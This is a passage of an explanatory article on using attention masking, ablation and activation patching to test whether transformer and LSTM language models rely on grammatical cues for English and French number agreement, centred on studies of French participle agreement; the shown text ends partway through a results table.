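# Counterfactual interventions on self-attention as tests of whether language models use grammatical cues

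## Agreement, attention and the ways of changing attention

Counterfactual interventions on self-attention are experiments on language models, the programs that predict which word comes next in a text. Self-attention is the part of the model that carries information from one word to another. The experimenter feeds in a sentence, alters the attention while the model processes it, and compares the prediction with the one the model makes when unaltered. Such experiments can be used to find out why a model chooses the right grammatical form, such as *is* rather than *are*. The model may rely on the word that determines the form under the rules of grammar, or on some other pattern that usually gives the same answer.

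### Number agreement as a test

A third-person English verb in the present tense agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*. In *the key to the cabinets is*, the verb is singular because *key* is singular, even though the plural *cabinets* is closer to the verb. *Key* is the cue, the word that grammatically determines the form of another. *Is* is the target, the word whose form the model has to choose. *Cabinets* is an attractor, a noun before the target whose number would give the wrong form. *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2022) uses cue and target in this sense for French, where some participles agree as well as verbs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as *the key to the cabinet* and *the keys to the cabinet*.

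Elman used agreement to study neural networks as early as 1989, but the modern test comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They cut Wikipedia sentences off just before a present-tense verb and had a network predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. This gave them about 1.35 million problems without marking any subjects by hand, because the original verb gave the answer. Their network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. They trained it on 9% of the problems and kept 90% for testing.

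The network that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict verb number was wrong in 0.83% of sentences. This is weak evidence that it learned grammar, because a second network, trained only on the nouns of each sentence, in order, was wrong in just 4.2% to 4.5%. Roughly 95% of the cases therefore need no syntax, since sentences are often short and the verb often stands right next to its subject.

The sentences with attractors are more informative. For singular subjects, the error rate was 0.4% when no noun came between subject and verb, 0.7% when the last noun in between was also singular, and 6.5% when it was an attractor. With four attractors it reached 17.6%, still far below the noun-only networks' error rate, which went as high as 84%. Errors were more common with relative clauses. In sentences like *the landmarks this article lists here are*, with one attractor and no *that* to introduce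 the clause, the network was wrong a quarter of the time, compared with 9.9% when *that* was included.

These results come from a network trained directly to choose between singular and plural. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the harder sentences, and they concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn agreement. But *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes later LSTMs that learned accurate agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian from next-word prediction alone, though they still did poorly on rarer constructions such as *the farmer that the parents love swims*. Transformers, the design behind current language models, did better still. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the small transformer BERT was close to perfect on the 2016 task and did not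 get noticeably worse when a sentence contained several attractors.

A correct verb does not show that the model found the subject, because the model may have used a surface heuristic, a rule that predicts the verb's form without using sentence structure. The obvious heuristic, "agree with the most recent noun", fails whenever that noun is an attractor. "Agree with the first noun of the sentence" works better, correctly giving *the key to the cabinets is* and *the keys to the cabinet are*. Attractors placed after the subject cannot reveal this heuristic, but *On the shelves the key is* can, since the heuristic predicts *are*. Experimenters should include such sentences, but they rule out only the heuristics that somebody has thought of. A model might also combine several weak heuristics, each correct where others fail.

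### How attention moves information

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, at every word position, and each layer updates these vectors. Models split some words into smaller pieces called tokens, but the examples below treat every word as one token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. The smallest standard version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often use, has twelve layers of twelve heads, 144 in all.

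Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head multiplies each vector by three matrices, fixed after training, to obtain a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how strongly $i$ reads from $j$. The head takes their dot product, divides it by the square root of $d$, the length of the query vector, and puts the scores for all positions through a function called softmax:

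$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Softmax makes every score positive and makes the results add up to one. The outcome $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's reading at position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would push softmax to extremes where training makes hardly any progress. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix brings the sum back to the size of the model's main vectors:

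$$r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O r_i$$

$W_O$ is the same for every sentence, so replacing $r_i$ with its value from another run has the same effect as replacing $o_i$ with its value from that run, and "head output" can refer to either.

A model that generates text from left to right must not use words that come later. Vaswani and colleagues prevented this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to one. Experimenters use the same method to hide a particular word from a head, which increases the head's weights on the remaining words.

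Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from, and values determine what information it takes from them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that these two operations are completely separable. An experimenter can therefore change the attention weights and leave the values alone, or the reverse.

The outputs of the heads go into the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its results. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

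$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of all the head outputs in the layer and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is a small feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every word in its vocabulary, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

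Agreement depends on attention because feed-forward networks process each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. After *the keys to the cabinet*, a left-to-right model predicts the verb from the vector at *cabinet*, the last word so far. The information that *keys* is plural can reach that vector only through attention heads.

The number of *keys* can reach *cabinet* directly or indirectly. In the direct route, a head at *cabinet* attends to *keys*. In the indirect route, a head in an earlier layer copies the number to *to* or the second *the*, and a later head copies it from there to *cabinet*. The information may also reach *cabinet* in an early layer and stay in the residual stream while later layers add to the stream. An intervention that blocks one route can leave the others open.

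### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Before researchers intervened on models, they mostly looked for grammar in them with probes. A probe is a classifier, often a very simple one, trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. For example, one could collect the vectors at *cabinet* from thousands of sentences and train a probe to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, those vectors contain the subject's number.

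A model's vectors may contain the subject's number even if the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is trained separately, after the model, so its training doesn't take into account how the model uses the vectors. For instance, a model might keep track of the subject's number because it helps predict a later *they* or *it*, but still make the verb agree with the nearest noun, and the probe would do equally well.

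Several results that Belinkov collects show how easily a probe can succeed. Probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which can be learned only by memorising. Flexible probes learned these too, so their high accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' vectors.

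*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on vectors that have no causal connection to the output. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probing, which tests whether a property is present, from causal probing, which examines how the model encodes and uses it. A failed probe also proves little, because the property may be present in a form that the classifier cannot read. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then following up with interventions.

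Inspecting attention weights is no substitute for intervening on attention. A head may put most of its weight on the subject without taking any information about grammatical number from it, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

An intervention can directly test whether a model uses a grammatical cue. "Counterfactual" here means that the experimenter runs the same model on the same sentence with one internal quantity changed, and observes what the output would have been. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that this is an advantage over medical trials, which have to compare different people because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. An experimenter can run a model on the same sentence any number of times and compare both outcomes.

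*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the intervention as computing everything before the chosen component normally, replacing the component's output with another value, and then computing everything after it with the replacement in place. Later layers respond to the change, so the experimenter measures the effect of the altered component together with the rest of the model's response to it.

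### Five interventions on one head

The experiments on agreement use five main ways of changing attention, and a small invented example is enough to show that they are not interchangeable. Take the words *the keys to the cabinet* and one head at the last position. Suppose that a value vector is a single number, positive if it favours *are* and negative if it favours *is*. The head gives weight 0.6 to *keys*, whose value is +1, weight 0.3 to the attractor *cabinet*, whose value is −1, and weight 0.1 to *to*, whose value is 0. The other words get no weight. The head's output is

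$$0.6 \times (+1) + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 0 = +0.3$$

which favours *are*, the correct form.

Attention masking sets chosen weights to zero, so that no information passes directly from one position to another. If the experimenter masks *keys* by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, the remaining weights of 0.3 and 0.1 scale up to 0.75 and 0.25. The output becomes 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.75, and the head now favours *is*. In their experiments on French, Li and colleagues masked the cue only from the position where the model predicts the target. Information about the cue could still reach that position indirectly, through other positions.

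Changing one number in the example shows how much that can matter. Suppose an earlier head has already copied some of the plural information from *keys* to *cabinet*, so that the value of *cabinet* is +0.2 instead of −1. Masking *keys* then leaves an output of 0.75 × 0.2 = +0.15. The output still favours *are*, although the head no longer attends to the subject, because *cabinet* carries plural information copied from the subject.

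Replacing attention weights means running the model on one sentence while giving a head the weights it had on another. Vig and colleagues did this to study gender bias in GPT-2. For agreement, the natural choice for the other sentence is the second member of the minimal pair, *the key to the cabinet*. If the head has the same weights there, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the output stays at +0.3. If the weights there were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the output would fall to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The values still come from the original sentence, so the intervention changes the output only if the number of the subject changes the head's weights.

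Zeroing a value vector removes a word's contribution but leaves the attention weights unchanged. The head still gives *keys* a weight of 0.6 but receives nothing from it, so the output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.3. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the technique and argues that it is better than the cruder method of deleting a word's vector from the layer's input. Deletion also alters the queries and keys, which changes how attention is distributed over all the other words. For a single head, setting the weight to zero after the softmax, with no rescaling, gives the same −0.3. Two experimenters who both report that they "set the attention to the subject to zero" may therefore have done different things.

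Ablating a head replaces its whole output with a constant. Zero ablation sets the constant to 0, while mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of sentences. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a model. The result of mean ablation depends on which sentences are in the set. If the set contained only the two sentences of this minimal pair, the constant would be −0.3.

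Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output on the other sentence of the pair. In *the key to the cabinet* the subject has the value −1, so with unchanged weights the head's output is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9. The experimenter inserts this value into the run on *the keys to the cabinet*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the usual procedure into three runs: a clean run, in which the experimenter saves the internal values; a corrupted run on the altered sentence; and a patched run on the altered sentence with one saved value inserted. The example here patches in the opposite direction, from the altered sentence into the original. Researchers use both directions, and the two can give different results in a real model. The later measures of necessity and sufficiency depend on this point.

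The five interventions therefore give five different estimates of how much this head matters. The output, originally +0.3, falls by 1.05 under masking, by 0.6 when the value vector is zero, by 0.3 under zero ablation and by 1.2 under patching. It does not fall when the weights are replaced.

All of these results are correct. The 0.6 is exactly what *keys* contributed. Masking removes the same 0.6 but also gives the attractor 0.45 more weight, so it combines the loss of the cue with a stronger effect from the wrong noun. Zero ablation removes *keys* and *cabinet* together, and the loss looks small because their effects oppose each other. The 1.2 is the full effect, through this head, of switching the subject from plural to singular. The unchanged output under replaced weights shows only that the head attends to the same positions whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the values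 carry the grammatical number. It does not show that the head is irrelevant to agreement.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation in most situations, and grammar illustrates why. Besides the subject's number, a head's output may also reflect that the text is English or that a verb is due. Ablation destroys all of this information, while patching from a minimal pair changes only what differs between the two sentences, here the subject's number. Patching therefore cannot detect components that work the same way in both sentences, such as one that marks *keys* as the subject whatever its number. Zhang and Nanda favour replacing a word with a comparable one over adding random noise to its vector, because they suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use.

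### Measuring the outcome

The outcome that matters is the model's choice of verb, which one head only partly determines. Suppose that the rest of the model adds +0.5 in favour of *are* and, for simplicity, does not react to changes in this head. The total for the unaltered sentence is then +0.8. Researchers report such effects in three main ways.

Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the model gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The probability ratio divides the probability of one form by that of the other. Vig and colleagues used a ratio of this kind for pronouns and other continuations. The logit difference is the logit of one form minus the logit of the other, here *are* minus *is*. The last two measures hold the same information, because the denominator of the softmax cancels:

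$$\frac{P(\textit{are})}{P(\textit{is})} = \exp\big(\mathrm{logit}(\textit{are}) - \mathrm{logit}(\textit{is})\big)$$

Applied to the invented example, they give the following values.

| Intervention | Head output | Logit difference | Probability ratio, *are* to *is* | Preferred form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | +0.8 | 2.23 | *are* |
| Masking *keys* | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.78 | *is* |
| Replacing the weights (same in both sentences) | +0.3 | +0.8 | 2.23 | *are* |
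| Zeroing the value of *keys* | −0.3 | +0.2 | 1.22 | *are* |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +0.5 | 1.65 | *are* |
| Patching the output | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.67 | *is* |

Accuracy reflects only the last column. Zeroing the value vector removes three quarters of the model's preference for *are*, but accuracy does not change because the preference stays above zero. Had the rest of the model added +0.2 instead of +0.5, the same intervention would have flipped the verb. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to search for the components that matter, though it suits a final check on whether the model gets the answer right. Li and colleagues, reviewing work by Newman and others, also mention that a model may rank these two verb forms correctly and still give more probability to verbs of the wrong number across the whole vocabulary, which accuracy on the pair would miss.

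Plain probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A component's effect on the logit difference depends less on the starting point, because heads add their outputs to the residual stream and the logit difference is a mostly linear function of that stream. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises *is* and *are* equally, such as evidence that a verb comes next. However, it can shrink either because the correct form's logit fell or because the incorrect form's rose. It will also shrink if an intervention merely damages the model and pushes all its predictions towards uniformity. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately as well.

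To compare sentences, Zhang and Nanda put the patching effect on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean run:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean sentence is *the keys to the cabinet*, with a logit difference of +0.8, and the corrupted sentence is *the key to the cabinet*. In the corrupted run, the head contributes −0.9 and the rest of the model contributes −0.7, for a total of −1.6. Replacing the head's −0.9 with its +0.3 from the clean run changes the total to −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. This restores (−0.4 + 1.6) / (0.8 + 1.6) = 0.5, or half, of the difference between the two sentences, but the model still prefers *is*.

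## French agreement and the shortcuts that predict it

In French, unlike in English, a past participle can agree with its object. This agreement can look almost the same in writing as agreement between subject and verb, although grammarians analyse the two differently. Li and colleagues built their experiments on this contrast. A model that relied only on surface patterns would probably treat such similar strings of words alike.

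### Two agreements that look alike

Both constructions contain an object relative clause, which describes a noun that is also the object of the clause's own verb. In the subject-verb construction, the main verb agrees with its subject across such a clause:

> *Les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent dans le jardin.*
> The cats that Noûr likes a lot play in the garden.

The cue is the plural *chats* and the target is *jouent*. The singular *Noûr*, closer to the verb, is an attractor. In the participle construction, the target stands inside the relative clause:

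> *Il aime les chats que Noûr a adoptés.*
> He loves the cats that Noûr has adopted.

The cue is again *chats*, and the plural shows in the final *-s* of *adoptés*. A participle used with *avoir* ("to have") agrees with its direct object only if the object comes before it, so *adopté* has no *-s* in *Noûr a adopté les chats* ("Noûr has adopted the cats"). The participle also agrees in gender, but Li and colleagues test only number agreement, which occurs in both constructions.

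Grammarians say the participle agrees with *que* ("that") because *que* is the object of *a adoptés*. It stands at the front of the clause and leaves a gap after the participle, where an object would normally go. *Que* takes its number from *chats*, although its form is the same in the singular and the plural, as Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé point out in *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?* (2022). The main verb *jouent* agrees directly with *chats* and has no grammatical relation to *que*. If a model follows the grammar, hiding *que* should harm its choice of participle much more than its choice of verb.

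Participle agreement is also rarer than subject-verb agreement, and speakers follow it less consistently. It is optional in colloquial French, and speakers often leave the participle in its masculine singular form. Nearly every sentence contains a subject and a verb that agree, but Li and colleagues found the participle construction in only 10,377 of the sentences their models learned from, or 0.35%, and a tenth of those broke the rule.

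### The sentences and the models

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) collected the participle sentences for an earlier study, *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* They ran automatic parsers over 8.6 million sentences from the French part of Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and extracted 68,497 with the right structure. They left out sentences in which the writer had not made the participle agree, and those with two nouns joined by *et* ("and") before *que*. On a smaller collection annotated by hand for grammar, the procedure found 102 of the 104 examples. For the later study, they extracted 27,582 subject-verb sentences from the same books. The cue and the target are on average 5 tokens apart in the participle sentences and 11 in the subject-verb sentences.

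Li and colleagues trained five transformers and five LSTMs on 90 million tokens of French Wikipedia and averaged the results for each architecture. Each transformer has 16 layers of 16 heads and about 127 million parameters, while each LSTM has 2 layers and about 48 million parameters. They acknowledge that this difference in size favours the transformers. All the models read from left to right, treat whole words as tokens, and receive everything before the target.

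The transformers were correct in 98.9% of the subject-verb sentences and 94.6% of the participle sentences. The LSTMs reached 94.3% and 82.1%.

### Five rules that need no grammar

To find out how much grammar these scores require, Li and colleagues wrote five surface heuristics and applied them to the same sentences. An example from a 2022 talk by Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, *Assessing the ability of neural language models to abstract syntactic representations*, contains both targets: *Les bureaux en métal qu'il a vus dans la rue sont beaux* ("The metal desks that he saw in the street are beautiful"). For each heuristic, the table gives its prediction for the participle *vus*, which should be plural, and its accuracy on the two test sets. The last three rows are for comparison.

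| The target takes the number of | Prediction for *vus* | Participles | Subject-verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first noun | plural (*bureaux*) | 69.5% | 83.7% |
| the most recent noun | singular (*métal*) | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| the most recent word marked for number | singular (*a*) | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| most of the words marked for number | singular (3 to 2) | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| the noun before the nearest *que* | singular (*métal*) | 95.7% | 91.6% |
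| Always singular | singular | 65% | 70% |
| LSTMs | | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| Transformers | | 94.6% | 98.9% |

Choosing the noun before *que* predicts participle agreement more accurately than the transformers do. The noun that *que* refers to usually comes right before it, so the shortcut fails only when a phrase such as *en métal* separates them. A transformer that used only this shortcut could match the overall score of the transformers tested. It would also depend on *que* as heavily as a model that followed the grammar, so an experiment that hides the word may not distinguish the two.

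The overall score on participles is therefore poor evidence that the models use grammar. The subject-verb score is better evidence, since the transformers beat the best heuristic by 7 points, but heuristics also get many of these sentences right. In the example, the "first noun" heuristic correctly predicts *sont*, so a model could get the verb right without identifying *bureaux* as the subject.

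### Grading the sentences by difficulty

Li and colleagues therefore grade each sentence by how many of the five heuristics give the right answer. If all five do, a model's correct answer is almost no evidence that it used grammar, but if none do, a model that answers correctly must have used something other than these heuristics. One sentence in the hardest grade is about men whom the speaker has stationed along the king's route that evening. The verb *prendront* ("will take") is plural because its subject is *les hommes* ("the men"). But the first noun, *soir* ("evening"), the most recent noun, *roi* ("king"), and the noun before the nearest *que*, *route* ("road"), are all singular, as are most of the words marked for number.

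| Heuristics that succeed | Participle sentences | LSTMs | Transformers | Subject-verb sentences | LSTMs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,149 | 95.3% | 99.2% | 14,708 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 12,711 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 3,799 | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 9,159 | 71.9% | 91.6% | 4,189 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 10,621 | 62.2% | 87.6% | 3,166 | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 2,870 | 37.4% | 77.9% | 1,451 | 81.2% | 96.8% |
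| 0 | 987 | 40.2% | 76.1% | 269 | 74.7% | 94.1% |

All the models get worse as the heuristics fail. Between the easiest grade and the hardest, the transformers lose less than 6 points on subject-verb agreement but 23 on participles, where the LSTMs fall below chance (50%). A model that followed one of the five heuristics would score 0% in the bottom row, so the transformers must be doing more than that.

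Success on the hardest sentences need not come from grammar, because the grades account only for the heuristics on the study's list. The 2021 study used four heuristics, which did not include "the noun before *que*", and put 3,149 participle sentences in its hardest grade. Adding that fifth heuristic left 987, so it alone solved about two thirds of the sentences that had seemed to need grammar. But the transformers do not appear to have depended on it. They scored 74.1% on the original 3,149 sentences, and a slightly better version of them scored 76.1% on the remaining 987.

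Shuffling the words gives more direct evidence that structure matters in the hard sentences. Li and colleagues shuffled the words before the participle in their 2021 test set. The transformers still scored 88.0% in the easiest grade, but in the hardest they fell from 74.1% to 32.6%, so whatever they use in the hard cases depends on word order.

### Singular and plural

The models are better at singular targets than at plural ones. For participles, the transformers score 99.2% on singulars and 86.2% on plurals, and the LSTMs score 95.4% and 57.2%. The gap is smaller for verbs, where the transformers score 99.4% on singulars and 97.8% on plurals. Li and colleagues cite a finding that third-person singular verbs are five to ten times as common as plural ones in written French, so when a model can't determine the number, predicting singular is more likely to be correct.

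This makes the scores harder to compare across grades, because the harder grades contain more plurals. In the easiest grade, 94% of the participles and 91% of the verbs are singular, while in the hardest, 99% of the participles and 96% of the verbs are plural. Singular words are so common that they often surround a plural cue, but plurals rarely surround a singular one. The falling scores therefore reflect both the loss of the heuristics and the change from singular to plural. Number cannot explain the whole drop, since the transformers' 76.1% in the hardest participle grade is still 10 points below their average for plural participles.

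In the hardest grade, 99% of the participles are plural, so a model that always chose the plural would score 99%. Neither design has that bias, so their scores are probably not inflated by it. But the hardest grade barely tests how the models handle a singular cue among plural attractors.

In 2021 Li and colleagues tried to separate number from sentence type by making every singular antecedent and participle plural, and every plural one singular. *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("the offers that the director has accepted") became *l'offre que le directeur a acceptée*. The transformers' accuracy fell from 93.5% to 81.3%. If accuracy on each number had stayed the same, the larger share of plurals would have lowered the total only to about 89%, which is less than half of the drop. Li and colleagues had no clear explanation for the rest. Part of it is probably that only the antecedent,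 its modifiers and the participle change, so a sentence made up entirely of singular words becomes one with a plural antecedent among singular words.

### Nonsense sentences

A model might also choose the right form because certain words often occur together in its training text. If *offres* often appeared with *acceptées*, the model could produce the *-s* without tracking number. To rule this out, Li and colleagues replaced each content word with a random word of the same category and grammatical form, a method they took from Gulordava and others. For example, *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées* became a phrase meaning "omelettes that the teacher has attached." They made three such versions of every sentence.

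Li and colleagues found that the transformers' accuracy fell from 98.9% to 95.5% on verbs and from 94.6% to 93.9% on participles. The LSTMs' accuracy fell by 7.3 and 5.0 points. Familiar word combinations therefore help the transformers a little, but the transformers mostly don't depend on them. Accuracy fell more on the hardest grade of the 2021 participle set, from 74.1% to 69.1%.

The nonsense test cannot show whether a model uses the five heuristics, however. The replacement words keep the number of the originals, so *omelettes* is plural like *offres*, and "the noun before *que*" works just as well in nonsense sentences. The grades and the nonsense sentences rule out different shortcuts, so neither can replace the other.

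### Newer models and human readers

Larger models also make errors on participles. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 openly available models on pairs of correct and incorrect Quebec French sentences from a government language guide. The 97 pairs on past participles cover the rules in general, not just relative clauses. Qwen2.5-7b, a Chinese model with about 7 billion parameters, preferred the correct sentence in 94.85% of these pairs, while the majority choice of twelve native speakers was correct in 90.72%. The difference is only four pairs, and the models may have seen the guide during training, but the human score shows that the written rule is hard for French speakers too.

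People also make attraction errors. They are more likely to say or accept *the key to the cabinets are* than *the key to the cabinet are*. A model that makes these errors may therefore still have learned the grammar, as people have. The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models, like people, do not get uniformly worse on difficult sentences, and suggests that the models may rely on specific patterns instead of one general rule.

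*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) found that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, did poorly when a verb had to agree with its subject across an object relative clause. People did about as well across these clauses as across other intervening material. Nearby nouns misled the networks most, while the noun's grammatical role mattered more for people.

Transformers have closed only part of this gap. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) compared eleven transformers, ranging from 124 million to 4 billion parameters, against published reading times. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. People tend to take longer to read words with higher surprisal. The models largely matched the readers on sentences with a prepositional phrase. The incorrect *were* was on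 average 2.4 bits less surprising after *the slogan on the posters* than after *the slogan on the poster*, which makes it about five times as probable, and people also read it faster.

The models no longer matched people on object relative clauses such as *the marines who the officer wants to promote*, where the verb has to agree with *officer* and not *marines*. People show attraction only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong, and none of the eleven models reproduced this pattern. Ten of them even gave the correct *want* a higher probability after *the marine who the officers* than after *the marines who the officers*, although the singular *marine* should, if anything, make a plural verb harder to predict.

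This English verb and the French participle occupy similar positions, but the verb agrees with a noun inside the relative clause and the participle with one outside it. In *les chats que Noûr a adoptés*, the auxiliary *a* agrees with *Noûr*, and the participle *adoptés* agrees with *chats*. The English results are therefore a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on one kind of agreement in a relative clause will score well on another.

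Evidence from other languages is also mixed. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, studied nouns that have the same form in different grammatical roles. In some languages, these ambiguous nouns mislead people more than unambiguous ones do. Turk and Neu report that models match people in English, German and Turkish, but only partly in Russian. In English, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.0 when its form was ambiguous and by 0.5 when it was not. The German figures were 0.60 and 0.66, which shows attraction but not the difference that people show. In Turkish, neither people nor models showed a difference, though the models' estimates were very uncertain. Singular nouns that merely look plural mislead Russian readers, but they hardly misled the models. Turk and Neu mention that ambiguous nouns lead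 people to make fewer errors in French, but they did not test French models.

Even a close match would not show that models and people work alike. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that attraction errors occur in the texts models learn from, so a model may simply be imitating those errors.

### Where the models store number

All of this evidence concerns what the models predict. To see whether the models process the two French constructions differently internally, Li and colleagues first trained probes to predict the target's number from word vectors in the transformer's last layer.

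| Position of the word | Participles | Subject-verb |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 58.6% | 59.5% |
| Between cue and target | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| After the target | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The low scores before the cue are expected, because a left-to-right model has not yet read the noun. The vectors of nearly all words between the cue and the target encode the cue's number. Li and colleagues also probed each position separately in phrases like *bureaux en métal qu'il a trouvés* ("metal desks that he has found"). The probes were almost perfect from the cue up to the target, even on the vector of an attractor such as *métal*. Their accuracy dropped quickly after the target, which suggests the model stops carrying the number forward once it has used it.

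The model does not always use the number information that probes can detect. In their 2022 study of participles, Li and colleagues found that probes on the words between cue and target were still 83.9% accurate in sentences where the transformer chose the wrong form, compared with 94.6% where it chose correctly. The information is also spread widely within each vector. A probe limited to 90 of the 768 dimensions reached 90.1% accuracy, yet one trained on the remaining dimensions still reached 93.8%. Deleting the dimensions that a probe relies on would therefore be a poor way to remove a word's number.

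The two constructions give nearly the same probe results, so the probes cannot show whether the model has one mechanism for both agreements or two. A model could store the plural of *chats* in every word up to the target and still retrieve it differently for *jouent* and *adoptés*. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) argues for shared components in large language models, whereas the grammar of *que* suggests that the mechanisms differ.

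## Masking the noun and the relative pronoun in French

The probes found the cue's number in nearly every word between the cue and the target, but they could not show which words the model uses to predict the target's form. In their 2022 talk, Li and colleagues described two possibilities, which may both be partly true. The model may rely on the grammatically relevant words (the cue and, for participles, *que*), or on all the words between the cue and the target. They tested this by hiding words from the model as it predicted the target and measuring how often it still predicted the right form.

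### How the mask works

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with *Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés* ("The gifts that the director has accepted"). At *a*, where the model predicts the participle, they set the attention weights on certain words to zero, then compare the probabilities of the plural *acceptés* and the singular *accepté*. They leave attention at the earlier positions unchanged. *Directeur* can therefore still attend to *cadeaux*, and *a* can attend to *directeur*, so information about the plural may reach *a* indirectly.

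There are four versions of the mask:

| Hidden words | Words that *a* can still read |
|---|---|
| None | *Les cadeaux que le directeur a* |
| The cue and its dependents | *que le directeur a* |
| *Que* | *Les cadeaux le directeur a* |
| The cue, its dependents and *que* | *le directeur a* |
| All other words between cue and target | *Les cadeaux que*, and perhaps *a* |

The cue's dependents are its determiner and adjectives, which an automatic parser identifies. Li and colleagues hide them because *les* alone would reveal that the noun is plural. Any words before the cue and its dependents stay visible in all four versions.

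The last row includes "perhaps" because two descriptions differ. In an earlier experiment on participles alone, Li and colleagues left the word before the target, usually the auxiliary, visible. In the later description, they exempt only the cue and *que*. Even if *a* cannot attend to itself, its vector stays in the residual stream, so the model does not lose the word altogether.

Li and colleagues built the mask by extending the one that hides later words from a left-to-right model. In a standard transformer, that mask applies to every head in every layer, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights. The French mask probably works the same way, but Li and colleagues don't say which layers it covers or whether the weights are rescaled. If it covered only some layers, the model could still attend to the masked words in the other layers. Rescaling would put more attention weight on attractors,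 which may cause part of any drop in accuracy.

### The results

The table gives the transformers' accuracy on all sentences and on the three hardest grades, where two, one or none of the five surface heuristics give the right answer.

| Sentences | Nothing hidden | Cue hidden | *Que* hidden | Both hidden | Other words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participles** | | | | | |
| All | 94.6% | 71.4% | 78.8% | 66.9% | 87.1% |
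| 2 heuristics | 87.4% | 30.1% | 49.4% | 19.6% | 70.8% |
| 1 heuristic | 76.9% | 25.0% | 32.1% | 12.6% | 67.9% |
| 0 heuristics | 73.8% | 33.1% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 63.0% |
| **Verbs** | | | | | |
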